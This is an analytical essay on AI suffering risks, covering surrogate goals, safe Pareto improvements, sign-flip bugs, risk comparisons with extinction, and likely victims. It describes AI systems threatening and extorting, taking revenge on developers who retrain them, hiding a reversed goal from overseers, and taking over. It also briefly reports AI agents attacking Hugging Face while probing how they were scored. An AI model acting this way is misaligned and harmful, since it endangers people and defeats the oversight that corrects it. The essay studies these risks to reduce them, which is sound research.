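Both policies reduce an opponent's reward for making excessive demands, but neither makes a breakdown less harmful. Surrogate goals are an attempt to do that. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named them a year later. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. She hopes that anyone who would have threatened to kill her will now threaten to make the sphere.

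Suppose the target in the running example refuses with probability 0.3. The AI expects to gain 2.5, and the expected real harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the AI instead threatens to make the sphere, at the same cost of 1 unit, and the target refuses just as often, the AI still expects to gain 2.5. The expected real harm falls from 3 to 0, because a failed threat now produces only a platinum sphere. The surrogate goal prevents the worst result of extortion, but the target still hands over 4 units 70% of the time.

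This works under three conditions:

- Threateners believe that the target really cares about the surrogate.
- They can threaten the surrogate as cheaply as the real thing.
- The surrogate doesn't invite threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

A surrogate goal deflects threats only if threateners believe it is real, but an agent that has adopted one would like to keep it secret, since nobody can target a goal they don't know about. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it. An AI might also let others run a faithful simulation of it, or its developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start. If threateners still think the goal is a trick, they will make the same threats they would have made without it, so the agent is no worse off.

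The other two conditions set an upper and a lower limit on how many units making the sphere should use up. If it used up 2 units, the AI would expect only 2.2 from threatening the sphere, so it would go back to threatening people. If it used up only half a unit, the AI would expect 2.65 and would switch to threatening the sphere, but threats would also become worthwhile against more targets. For example, against a target that refuses 85% of the time, a threat that uses up half a unit when carried out gains 0.175 on average, whereas one that uses up 1 unit loses 0.25.

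Baumann therefore wants threats to be about as attractive as they were before, but he admits that this is hard to arrange. Threats to make spheres are legal, unlike death threats, and advances in mining could make platinum cheap. A better surrogate goal might be to prevent threateners from burning their own money. If an agent minds this as much as it minds a threatener spending the same money on harm, both threats cost the threatener the same amount. Researchers have tried to give language-model agents this surrogate goal through prompts, fine-tuning and extra software around the model.

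Matching threateners' average loss from carrying out a threat isn't enough if they differ in ways the target can't see. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models threateners who privately know how much they would lose, for example in reputation, by carrying out each kind of threat. Suppose some would lose only 0.5 by harming people, while everyone would lose 1 by carrying out a threat against the sphere. Those threateners expect to gain 2.65 from threatening people and 2.5 from threatening the sphere. The target could get them to threaten the sphere instead by refusing surrogate threats only 27% of the time rather than 30%, but this would make threats more profitable for all other threateners too.

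The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both. Baumann recommends a surrogate that can get worse without limit, so that someone who wants a bigger threat will threaten to make a bigger sphere rather than also threaten Alice's life. Surrogate goals are harder to use with many agents, because a threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on relatives who love her, while a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her. Someone who wants to coerce the whole family may still prefer the death threat. The relatives could avoid this by coordinating their surrogates, but each might do better by choosing one that fewer people threaten.

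Surrogate goals fail against an opponent who wants the real harm. After a refusal, an AI with s = 0.2 towards the people it threatened gains 1 by hurting them and loses 1 by making a sphere. Even if it had threatened only the sphere, it would still want to hurt the people. Making the sphere might satisfy an AI that is spiteful towards the target itself, since the target truly hates the sphere, but an AI that is sadistic, or that hates the humans the target is protecting, would get nothing from it.

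### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal changes what happens when bargaining fails, without changing the bargaining itself. Safe Pareto improvements generalise this idea. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer considered principals who can't predict how their delegates will play a game for them. They call a new game a safe Pareto improvement if every principal does at least as well in it as in the original, however the delegates play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) adds that at least one possible outcome must become strictly better.

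"However the delegates play" still rests on two assumptions about their play, without which one could not compare two games. First, delegates never choose an action if some alternative is better for them whatever the other side does. Second, they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure, meaning that renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one game into the other.

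The second column below shows the payoffs in a version of Chicken. The third column adds an invented assumption that the principals can replace the crash with a harmless one worth 0 to each. The last column is based on a scheme from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| What the drivers choose | Original game | With a harmless crash | Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme |
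|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Making the crash harmless encourages recklessness, so it isn't a safe improvement by itself. In the original game, daring is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver dares is below one in six. With a harmless crash, that threshold rises to two in three. The principals therefore instruct their delegates to treat the harmless crash as if it were worth −9. The delegates face the same numbers as before and should play the same way, but whenever both dare, the principals get 0 instead of −9.

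Sauerberg and Oesterheld improve the outcome without changing what either driver wants. In their game, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and itself nothing. It would never do this unprompted, since swerving is always better for it. Before playing, the drivers bind themselves to act on the result of a "token game", in which each writes down "dare" or "swerve". If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2. The token game replaces every original payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. This keeps the structure of the original game, so daring is still worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver dares is below one in six.

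The drivers don't have to agree on who would have won. They could instead flip a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 3 to each on average, but a driver confident of getting 5 would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also allow players to destroy some of their own payoff or to sell outsiders a contract that depends on the result. In experiments on randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments between players, made safe improvements much more common.

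"Safe" here means safe only for the parties in the bargain. If the crash stood for the torture of people whom neither driver cared about, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme would still allow it in 5/12 of the cases where both dare. In DiGiovanni's example, AIs that fail to reach a deal simulate a war and honour its result without fighting. He mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent. The simulated soldiers would have to lack consciousness, or the simulation could cause the sort of suffering it was meant to prevent.

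### Would agents agree to them?

Agents may reject a scheme even if it would benefit all of them. DiGiovanni lists three obstacles. An agent may fear that others who accept the scheme will bargain harder because conflict has become less harmful. It may also fear that those who stay out will bargain harder against it. Finally, agents may insist on different schemes, which recreates the original bargaining problem.

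DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that act through programs that can take each other into account. They propose "renegotiation". Suppose one AI demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under renegotiation, both still make these demands. If the demands clash, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, such as both attempting a takeover without the device. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome.

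They prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers a scheme of this kind that leaves every agent at least as well off as if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In Chicken, a driver who swerves when the other dares gets 1, so after a clash each driver would get at least 1 instead of −9. If the fallback gives each driver exactly 1, a driver gains nothing by daring against an opponent who is certain to dare. But a driver who is unsure whether the opponent will dare could now dare without risk, since daring would never be worse than swerving. An agent must therefore offer the fallback only to opponents who haven't raised their demands because of it. DiGiovanni says that one of the published algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

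Making the offer conditional requires agents to verify what their counterparts would have done in other circumstances. One test is whether an agent would have made the same demand if its counterpart had stayed out of the scheme. A stricter test is whether it would have made the same demand if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart would stay out, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter test is necessary. Oesterheld has also pointed out that showing a scheme beats the default way of bargaining doesn't show that agents should prefer it to every other option.

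The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, which DiGiovanni leads, concentrates on keeping these options open. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because early AIs or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid this by letting the AI adopt one when no human can be reached. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before making other commitments. Otherwise the agent could make its demands first, knowing that it would soon have little to lose from the threats they provoke.

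The Center on Long-Term Risk published the agenda in April 2026 and has since reported its first tests of whether current models are willing to make commitments that would rule out such improvements. It is also building a benchmark of how well models understand the subject, but says it has very few people to do the work. Promoting these ideas could backfire. DiGiovanni worries that training models to avoid rash commitments might make them slow to adopt the commitments that safe improvements require.

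Spite undermines this approach more deeply than a lack of trust does, because a sufficiently spiteful agent isn't better off when its enemy is spared. Replacing the real crash in Chicken saves each driver 9, which is worth 9 − 9s to a spiteful driver, so one with s above 1 prefers the real crash. The problem is worse in lopsided conflicts, and in the running example the AI would object to sparing its target at any s above 0.1. If an agent is purely spiteful, no Pareto improvement exists.

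### Hyperexistential separation

All these proposals assume that the AI protecting people knows what it wants to prevent. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that this knowledge can be dangerous if it forms part of the AI's goals. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes that developers keep an AI's design far from any that would produce such an outcome.

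Suppose an AI contains an exact statement of human values, V, and tries to maximise it. Adding a minus sign would make it minimise V and create the worst future people can imagine. A software bug or cosmic ray could in principle flip the sign, and an extortionist could use V to work out the most effective threat. An AI that maximises the number of paperclips is much further from that outcome, because reversing its goal would make it minimise paperclips, not human values.

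One possible patch, which resembles a surrogate goal, is to add a harmless event to the AI's goals and rank it below everything else, so that an AI with a flipped sign produces that event instead of suffering. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. He thinks the patch would fail, because the AI would see that the event is likely only because its goals mention it, and would leave it out of its successor's goals. Baumann replies that the AI could be made to care about keeping its modified goals, and doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. He also mentions a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong to pick two excellent outcomes and value one at 1, the other at −1 and everything else at 0. Under certain assumptions, the result would be good whether the AI maximised or minimised this goal.

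Yudkowsky prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the AI's goals. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect its operators hadn't approved, so it wouldn't need a full account of human values. If people trained it on labelled examples, they would give death and every fate worse than death the same label. If its goals were then reversed, the AI would have no reason to prefer torture to death. A selfish threatener would also gain nothing by threatening torture instead of death, since the AI would treat both threats alike.

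The drawback is that such an AI wouldn't prefer a quick death for its principals to endless torture if it had to choose. The proposal also fits current AI systems poorly. Language models learn from human writing, which describes in detail what people dread, so developers can't easily keep that knowledge out of the models. They may still be able to keep it out of a model's goals, but that requires more control over those goals than current training methods provide.

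Separation makes an AI built to help people less likely to end up tormenting them, but it doesn't protect them from a different AI that already wants people to suffer and can find out for itself what hurts them. If the helpful AI treats torture as no worse than death, it also has less reason to make the concessions that might save people from the hostile one.

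## How the risk compares with extinction in likelihood and weight

Researchers who work on surrogate goals or hyperexistential separation could be working on preventing extinction instead. Whether they have chosen well depends partly on how likely vast suffering is compared with extinction and how much worse it would be. There is hardly any data on the likelihoods. People who agreed on them could still disagree about how much worse vast suffering would be, because that depends on their values.

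### Why vast suffering looks less likely

DiGiovanni thinks that reducing suffering risks could be a top priority, but he says the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. An AI with almost any ambitious goal might kill people who were in its way, but it would create suffering on a vast scale only if it had an unusual goal or was in an unusual situation. Very good futures may be as rare among the possible ones as futures with astronomical suffering, but many people are working towards the good ones and hardly anyone is trying to bring about the others.

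Vast suffering also requires more things to go wrong than extinction does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI takes control and kills everyone. For vast suffering to follow, digital minds must be able to suffer (say 50%), the AI must have a reason to create such minds and make them suffer (10%), and it must act on that reason on an astronomical scale (20%). Multiplying all four numbers gives 0.1%, a hundredth of the risk of extinction. The result is very sensitive to these guesses. If each of the three extra steps had a 50% chance, vast suffering would be an eighth as likely as extinction. The calculation also leaves out futures in which humans stay in control and cause the suffering themselves.

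Astronomical suffering has no direct precedent, which is another reason for doubt. Humanity has never died out either, but many other species have, including many that humans wiped out without meaning to.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to understand how they were being scored. That suggests indifference to the victims rather than malice, although it is little evidence of what goals more capable systems would have.

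### Why a low probability is not a reason for complacency

The argument that most possible goals ignore suffering is weaker for AI systems trained on human data. DiGiovanni gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023 that it may have learned from human writing. As with the fine-tuned models discussed earlier, a chatbot's hostile remarks are poor evidence of a lasting goal, but they do show that a model trained on human text can easily behave cruelly.

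Few agents want suffering for its own sake, but an AI that only wants resources can still end up carrying out a threat that failed to get it what it wanted. Wars between people have caused enormous suffering even when neither side particularly wanted it.

Cruelty also has a long history, as does the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that this belief is an accident that will fade away. He adds that people who enjoy hurting others may be unusually likely to seek power and to get it, because sadism tends to go with a talent for manipulation. An AI that preserved such a person's values could make the cruelty permanent.

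The nearest precedent in scale is factory farming, where suffering is a by-product. Technology made factory farming possible, and most people went along with it. DiGiovanni also mentions more hopeful trends, such as growing moral concern for other beings. History shows that humans will tolerate immense suffering, but we can't use it to estimate how often an AI would cause such suffering.

An unlikely outcome can account for most of the expected suffering. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future with 1 unit of suffering and a 1% chance of one with 10,000 units. The expected total is 0.99 + 100, so about 99% of it comes from the unlikely future. Making that future slightly less likely would reduce expected suffering more than removing all the suffering from the likely one.

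### Near misses and the sign-flip bug

A near miss, where an AI's goals almost match human values, can happen when developers get one step backwards. To make an AI prevent suffering, they have to give it a way to recognise suffering and then make it act on what it recognises. If only the second step is reversed, the AI correctly recognises suffering but tries to create more of it, as with Yudkowsky's flipped sign.

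DiGiovanni describes a mistake short of a complete reversal, in which an AI cares about sentient minds but has a flawed idea of happiness. It deliberately fills the world with minds that it thinks are happy but are actually suffering. This mistake may be harder to notice than a reversal, because the AI would sincerely describe its aim as making everyone happy.

A bug has already reversed a model's training goal on a small scale. In 2019, OpenAI researchers wanted to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but it learned to produce that text instead, as DiGiovanni recounts. The bug was so effective because the human ratings contained detailed information about what people disliked, which the reversed training used to find the worst text. The harm was limited to bad writing, and OpenAI turned the model off.

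Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about commitment races, discussed in an informal online exchange whether a bug like this could cause a catastrophe. Looking back, he thought he would have put the chance at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. He lowered his guess to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing the argument that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would behave badly while it was still too weak to stop people from switching it off. He still worried that an AI might learn faster than expected, or that the people in charge might be grossly negligent.

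The person who made that argument put the chance below one in a million for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, and said such a bug usually produces an AI that fails to learn at all. He thought the danger would be more realistic if developers first built a very capable system and then inserted a goal into it, but he doubted anyone would build AI that way.

This part of his argument looks weaker now, because a language model already knows a great deal by the time developers start to shape its behaviour. The model in the 2019 case, for example, could already write before OpenAI trained it on ratings. A capable model that acquired a reversed goal during this later training might already know enough to hide it. But the later training usually adjusts many habits rather than inserting a single goal, and a model that began giving people the opposite of what they asked for would be hard to miss.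 A reversal after deployment might be more dangerous, because fewer people might be checking for one.

### What the published guesses say

The best-known comparison comes from Paul Christiano, who guessed in a 2017 online discussion that vast suffering was about 100 times less likely than extinction. He thought conflict was one of the few causes under discussion that made sense. He also guessed that the direct ways then available to reduce the risk were perhaps ten times less effective than work on extinction. He didn't derive either figure from a model, and he wrote before today's language models existed.

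Another estimate, from a later forum post, is a self-described "wild guess" that the chance of a suffering risk is about a tenth of the chance that several rival AIs become powerful at around the same time. People who work on the subject have not reached a consensus, and all of these figures rest only on individual judgement.

The figures are hard to compare because Kokotajlo's is the absolute probability of one kind of accident, while Christiano's is a ratio covering many causes. If we assume a 10% chance of extinction, Christiano's ratio implies a 1 in 1,000 chance of vast suffering. Kokotajlo's sign error would make up about a thirtieth of that chance, so the two guesses are compatible. If we also assume a 50% chance of several rival AIs, the forum guess implies a 5% chance of vast suffering, fifty times what Christiano's ratio gives.

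Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what people count as vast suffering. Christiano was mainly concerned with "optimized suffering", in which an agent uses its resources to produce as much suffering as it can. An AI that ran huge numbers of miserable worker programs would meet the definitions of a suffering risk without optimising for misery, so anyone who includes such cases should give a higher figure. People also disagree about whether machines can suffer, whether one AI will take over or several will compete, and how often serious threats fail.

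Estimates of this risk could be biased in either direction. Much of the early research began by imagining the worst possible outcome and then looking for ways it could happen, and people who search this way tend to become too confident in the ones they find. But suffering on this scale is unpleasant to think about and sounds like science fiction, which may lead others to dismiss it too quickly.

### Could alignment work make suffering more likely?

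If near misses are more likely than complete failures to cause vast suffering, partial progress in alignment could make extinction less likely but vast suffering more likely. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three kinds of AI. A "far miss" has goals unrelated to human values and always kills everyone, and one in 1,000 also causes vast suffering. A near miss spares humanity, but one in 100 causes vast suffering. A success causes neither extinction nor vast suffering.

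| State of alignment research | Far miss | Near miss | Success | Chance of extinction | Chance of vast suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little progress | 80% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.13% |
| Partial progress | 40% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0.29% |
| Great progress | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.055% |

Moving from little to partial progress on alignment halves the risk of extinction but more than doubles the risk of vast suffering. Further progress reduces both.

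Some people who work on AI safety think the top row was never a realistic starting point. Every developer wants its AI to do what it was built to do, and would try the obvious methods even if nobody else were working on alignment. They think those methods would get AI somewhere near human values but not all the way, so the real starting point is the middle row, and more alignment work would reduce both risks. Sceptics reply that nobody knows what degree of alignment is most dangerous. Each improvement might make an AI more interested in minds and more likely to create them, while leaving plenty of room for mistakes.

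Successful alignment may also lead to vast suffering. DiGiovanni warns that progress in alignment could let a malevolent person control a powerful AI, and that an AI with ordinary human values might spread life through space without doing much to prevent its suffering. If one in 500 successes led to vast suffering in these ways, the three figures in the last column would rise to 0.16%, 0.36% and 0.235%. Even with great progress, the risk of vast suffering would then be higher than with little progress, though the risk of extinction would still be far lower.

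Alignment also reduces some suffering risks. An AI that nobody controls might run large numbers of programs that suffer to carry out its plans, and might be quicker to start a destructive war. DiGiovanni weighs these effects and concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing suffering risks, which is a much weaker claim than that it is harmful. This conclusion gives people who care about suffering a reason to support more specific work, such as making AI systems less prone to conflict, but not a good reason to oppose alignment.

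Teaching an AI everything people care about and then letting it act on a vast scale carries more near-miss risk than building the limited sort of AI that Yudkowsky prefers.

### Combining probability and badness

A simple way to compare the two risks is to multiply the probability of each by how bad it would be. Vast suffering is the greater risk if

P(suffering) × badness of suffering > P(extinction) × badness of extinction

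which means that the ratio of badness (suffering to extinction) has to be larger than the ratio of probabilities (extinction to suffering). If extinction is 100 times as likely, vast suffering has to be more than 100 times as bad. If work on suffering risks is also ten times less effective, as Christiano guessed, it has to be more than 1,000 times as bad before that work becomes the better use of an extra hour.

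DiGiovanni gives reasons to think work on suffering risks could be more effective than this. Few people have tried it, so the best opportunities may still be available. Developers might also need to solve only part of the alignment problem, for instance by keeping an AI from becoming spiteful even if they can't make it share human values.

The ratio of badness depends on what the world would be like if neither catastrophe happened. Suppose a good future is worth V, extinction is worth nothing, and a future of vast suffering contains an amount of suffering D. Somebody who gives suffering k times as much weight as happiness values that future at −kD. Compared with the good future, extinction loses V and vast suffering loses V + kD, so the ratio of badness is

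1 + k × D/V

For a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, k is 1. The table uses invented values to show how the ranking changes with k and D/V, assuming extinction is 100 times as likely as the suffering outcome.

| Weight on suffering (k) | Suffering in the bad future relative to value of the good one (D/V) | Ratio of badness | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Extinction, by 50 to 1 |
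| 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 | Suffering, by about 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 | About equal |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,001 | Suffering, by about 1,000 to 1 |

When someone is unsure how bad vast suffering is relative to extinction, the choice of unit can determine which appears worse. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a view on which vast suffering is a million times as bad as extinction and a view on which extinction is a million times as bad as vast suffering. If she sets the badness of extinction at 1 on both views, vast suffering has an average badness of about 500,000. If she sets vast suffering at 1 instead, extinction has an average badness of about 500,000. Christiano had this problem in mind when he objected in 2017 to the claim that vast suffering could be a million times worse than extinction. He argued that one should compare the expected badness of the two outcomes rather than average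 the ratio. That comparison requires a common unit for different moral views, and philosophers don't agree on how to find one.

### How moral views fill in the ratio

Suffering-focused views give much more weight to reducing suffering than to creating happiness. On some of these views, enough happiness can still outweigh suffering. On others, including some forms of negative utilitarianism, no amount of happiness can make up for the most severe suffering. Vast suffering is then effectively infinitely worse than extinction, which makes it the greater risk however unlikely it is.

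These views can imply that a mostly happy future is worse than extinction. Somebody with k = 100 would have to consider a future with 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering worse than nothing, so extinction would be an improvement, at least if it were painless. Many people find this absurd, since most of us want to go on living even though we know we might one day be in terrible pain. Defenders can answer that evolution gave us a strong attachment to life whether or not our lives are good, so this preference is weak evidence against their view. But evolution also gave us our horror of pain, so the same doubt applies to the intuition that supports their view. Defenders can also say that killing is wrong even when it would reduce suffering, and that people with different values ought to cooperate. These principles rule out trying to end the world, but they don't make extinction a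 bad outcome.

Symmetric utilitarians treat a unit of happiness as exactly as good as a unit of suffering is bad. For them, extinction is a disaster mainly because it destroys an enormous amount of future happiness. Whether they consider a bad future worse than extinction depends on how much misery it could hold compared with the happiness of a good one. Misery may be easier to produce, because a good life needs many things to go right at once, such as health, freedom and friendship, while severe pain is enough to ruin one. But engineered minds might be able to experience intense happiness just as easily. The 2017 discussion included a guess that the chance of this is more than 25%.

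Symmetry also lets the happiness of some minds cancel out the torture of others. A universe with a trillion tortured minds would count as excellent if it also contained enough happy ones, although their happiness does nothing for the victims. A utilitarian can reply that we routinely accept smaller trade-offs of this kind, as when we build roads knowing that some people will die on them. But drivers get something in return for the risk, and minds created only to suffer do not. DiGiovanni mentions a common intuition between the two positions, that extra happy lives add less and less value as their number grows, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. On that view, D can keep growing after V has levelled off, so the ratio rises with the size of the future.

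Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people. On a strict version, only people who exist already, or who will exist whatever we choose, can be wronged by our choice. Extinction is then terrible because it kills about eight billion people. The happy lives that never begin don't matter, and neither do minds that an AI creates to torture, since they wouldn't have existed otherwise. If everyone alive today died in both catastrophes, the two would be equally bad, and extinction would be the greater risk because it is more likely.

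It is very hard to believe that creating somebody to torture them harms nobody. To avoid this conclusion, many people accept what philosophers call the Asymmetry, which says that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Under the Asymmetry, if an AI created 10^25 miserable minds, and each miserable life was as bad as one death, the suffering would be about 10^15 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. But future happiness would not count in favour of any outcome, even though future misery would count against it. Almost any long future will contain some miserable lives, so people who accept the Asymmetry have to explain why it would be right for humanity to continue once those already alive have died.

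Someone who can't choose between these views might look for a priority that most of them share. DiGiovanni suggests preventing severe suffering, because moral views differ less about whether such suffering is bad than about what is good. The opposing argument is that humanity has to survive to work out which view is right, so preventing extinction should come first. He replies that in futures with vast suffering, people would probably have lost control too, either to an AI or because distant colonies could no longer coordinate. They could still reflect on morality, but they couldn't act on their conclusions.

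## Whether the victims would be people alive now or future minds

Many people care more about themselves and their families than about minds that don't exist yet, though few accept the strict person-affecting view that torturing newly created minds wrongs nobody. They may want to know what fraction of the risk "affects humans". That could mean the share of scenarios in which living people are among the victims, the share of all victims who are living people, or the share of the expected suffering that living people would experience. These fractions can differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

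### Three ways to count

Suppose a misaligned AI has caused suffering on a huge scale in one of two ways. There is a 0.7 probability that it tormented the 8 billion people alive now, and a 0.3 probability that it instead created 10^15 digital minds and tormented them. The probabilities and the number of digital minds are invented.

Living people are among the victims in 70% of these scenarios. The expected number of living victims is 0.7 × 8 billion, or 5.6 billion, and the expected number of digital victims is 0.3 × 10^15, or 300 trillion. Living people therefore make up about 0.002% of the expected victims. If the AI also tormented everyone alive whenever it tormented digital minds, living people would be among the victims in every scenario, but they would make up less than 0.003% of the expected total.

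Living people could still bear most of the suffering if the digital minds suffered only briefly, for instance in short simulations. The table assumes that each living victim suffers for 50 years and that everyone's suffering is equally intense.

| How long each digital mind suffers, as it experiences time | Living people's share of the expected suffering |
|---|---|
| One hour | 89% |
| One day | 25% |
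| 50 years | 0.002% |
| 1,000 years | 0.00009% |

A similar gap between typical and average outcomes appears in forecasts of ordinary AI use. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050. In his median forecast, most of them are companions, personal secretaries and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many people want them. Participants in simulations and replacements for office workers make up most of his averages, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of these. Shiller counts any system with enough outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, so his figures don't measure how many could suffer.

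### The possible victims

The literature mentions at least five kinds of victim:

- **Living people.** This can mean those alive today or those alive when an AI takes over, who would be partly different people if that were decades away.
- **Copies of living people.** An AI might scan someone's brain and run it as a program, or build a likeness from records of what the person wrote and did.
- **Newly made digital minds.** These have no living original and needn't resemble humans.
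- **AI systems themselves.** These include the models that developers train, an AI's rivals, and the worker programs it builds.
- **Animals.** They could be on Earth, on planets that humans or AIs settle, or inside simulations.

### Whom each mechanism would strike

Living people are the most direct targets of revenge, because a vengeful AI wants to hurt those who have already wronged it. There may be few of them, since the AI might resent only the developers who tried to retrain it or the officials who refused its demands, and some of the offenders might be other AIs. But if it regarded a copy of an offender as the offender, it could punish each one many times by making copies. A trillion copies of each of a thousand people would be 10^15 victims.

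A sadistic AI has a reason to create minds that suffer, but a merely spiteful one may only want to thwart those who already exist, including other AIs. An AI that hated humans in particular would endanger living people and any digital minds it considered human.

Whom a threatener would choose to harm depends on what its target cares about. A government would concede most to protect its own citizens, whereas an AI that cared equally about all minds could be threatened with harm to any of them. Suppose an aligned AI considers the torture of one living person as bad as the torture of 1,000 new digital minds, but capturing and holding a living person takes as many resources as running a million new minds. With the same resources, a threatener could then make a threat a thousand times as bad by using new minds. Threatening living people would work better only if the aligned AI cared over a million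 times as much about each of them as about each new mind.

Living people have one advantage as hostages because everyone knows they can suffer. In an online debate about the danger to people alive today, one participant objected that a threat to torture simulated minds would fail unless the threatener could prove they were conscious. But the target doesn't need to be certain. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the minds could feel, the threatener could compensate by creating ten times as many. The objection is stronger early on, when an AI may not have enough computers to run many minds but could already attack cities.

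Simulations for research would mostly involve minds that aren't copies of anyone. An AI studying human psychology could use generic people, and Sotala and Gloor expect it to destroy them when it finished. It would be very unlikely to recreate a living person by chance, since there are far more possible minds than any computer could run. It might copy particular people to predict what they would do, but those predictions would matter mainly while the people could still oppose it. If it simulated evolution, nearly all the victims would be animals. The victims might not come from Earth's history at all. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* gives the example of an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations.

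If an AI used pain to control its worker programs, the victims would be AI systems. This could happen even if the AI had benevolent goals. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that tries to maximise happiness and accepts an estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. It might build robots that suffer rather than take the time to design painless ones.

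Near misses could harm almost anyone. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might give too much weight to values that people once held or still hold. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, and an AI that learned this kind of priority could impose it on living people and their descendants. By contrast, an AI that cared only about humans might treat living people well while ignoring suffering in animals, its own worker programs and any simulated minds that weren't sufficiently human.

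### Would living people still be there?

An AI can torment living people only if some of them survive its takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people now alive on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. That would leave about 4 billion survivors on average, though they wouldn't necessarily suffer. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks rapid industrial growth is unlikely to kill people incidentally because they would fight back. If he is right, the number of living people an AI could torment is probably close to either 8 billion or zero.

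An AI with access to the resources of space would need very few of them to keep people alive. Redwood Research estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, programs that continue a scanned human mind, might take about a trillionth. This is why Redwood Research thinks a slight preference for human survival could be enough to save many people. But a slight wish to hurt people could also be enough for an AI to keep them alive for that purpose.

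Participants in the online debate gave several reasons to expect death rather than torment. One was that if we know nothing about what a misaligned AI will want, we should spread our probability over all possible goals, very few of which involve humans. Nobody knows how few, because there is no natural way to count goals. Assigning a probability of one-half to goals that involve humans and one-half to goals that don't would be arbitrary, but any other division also needs a justification.

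A more exact version of this argument uses the complexity of goals, since preserving or recreating particular people takes longer to specify than making paperclips. One formal version of Occam's razor, the Solomonoff prior, halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. If a goal about living people took 200 extra bits, its prior probability would be lower by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. Bostrom has estimated that the future could have room for 10^58 centuries of simulated human life. Even if such a goal would fill all of them with misery, a probability that small would add less than one year of misery to the expected total.

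Both arguments assume we know almost nothing about how the AI got its goals. But training tends to produce proxies for what developers wanted, not random goals. A language model has also learned so much about people that it may need very few extra bits to represent a goal about them. The arguments also don't cover revenge that an AI adopts as a bargaining tactic, or threats it makes to get paperclips, since in those cases its original goal needn't involve people.

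However, a goal that involves humans may not involve the people alive now. An AI that learned to seek approval might make molecular smiley faces or, as a commenter on Redwood Research's notes suggests, crude simulated humans that praise it all day. Redwood Research accepts that misaligned AIs might acquire preferences about people because people are so prominent in their training, but it thinks an AI that reflected on such a preference would probably end up with one less specific than a preference about everyone now alive. It guesses that an AI's active wish to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them, adds only about an 8% chance of many deaths after a takeover.

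Most people in AI safety worry about extinction, and most who study suffering risks write about animals, worker programs or minds in the far future. This is another reason to expect people alive now to be killed rather than made to suffer, but it is weak evidence, because researchers choose topics for importance as well as likelihood. Someone who expects 10^25 future minds will write about them even if she also thinks living people are in serious danger.

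### An aligned AI as a reason to take hostages

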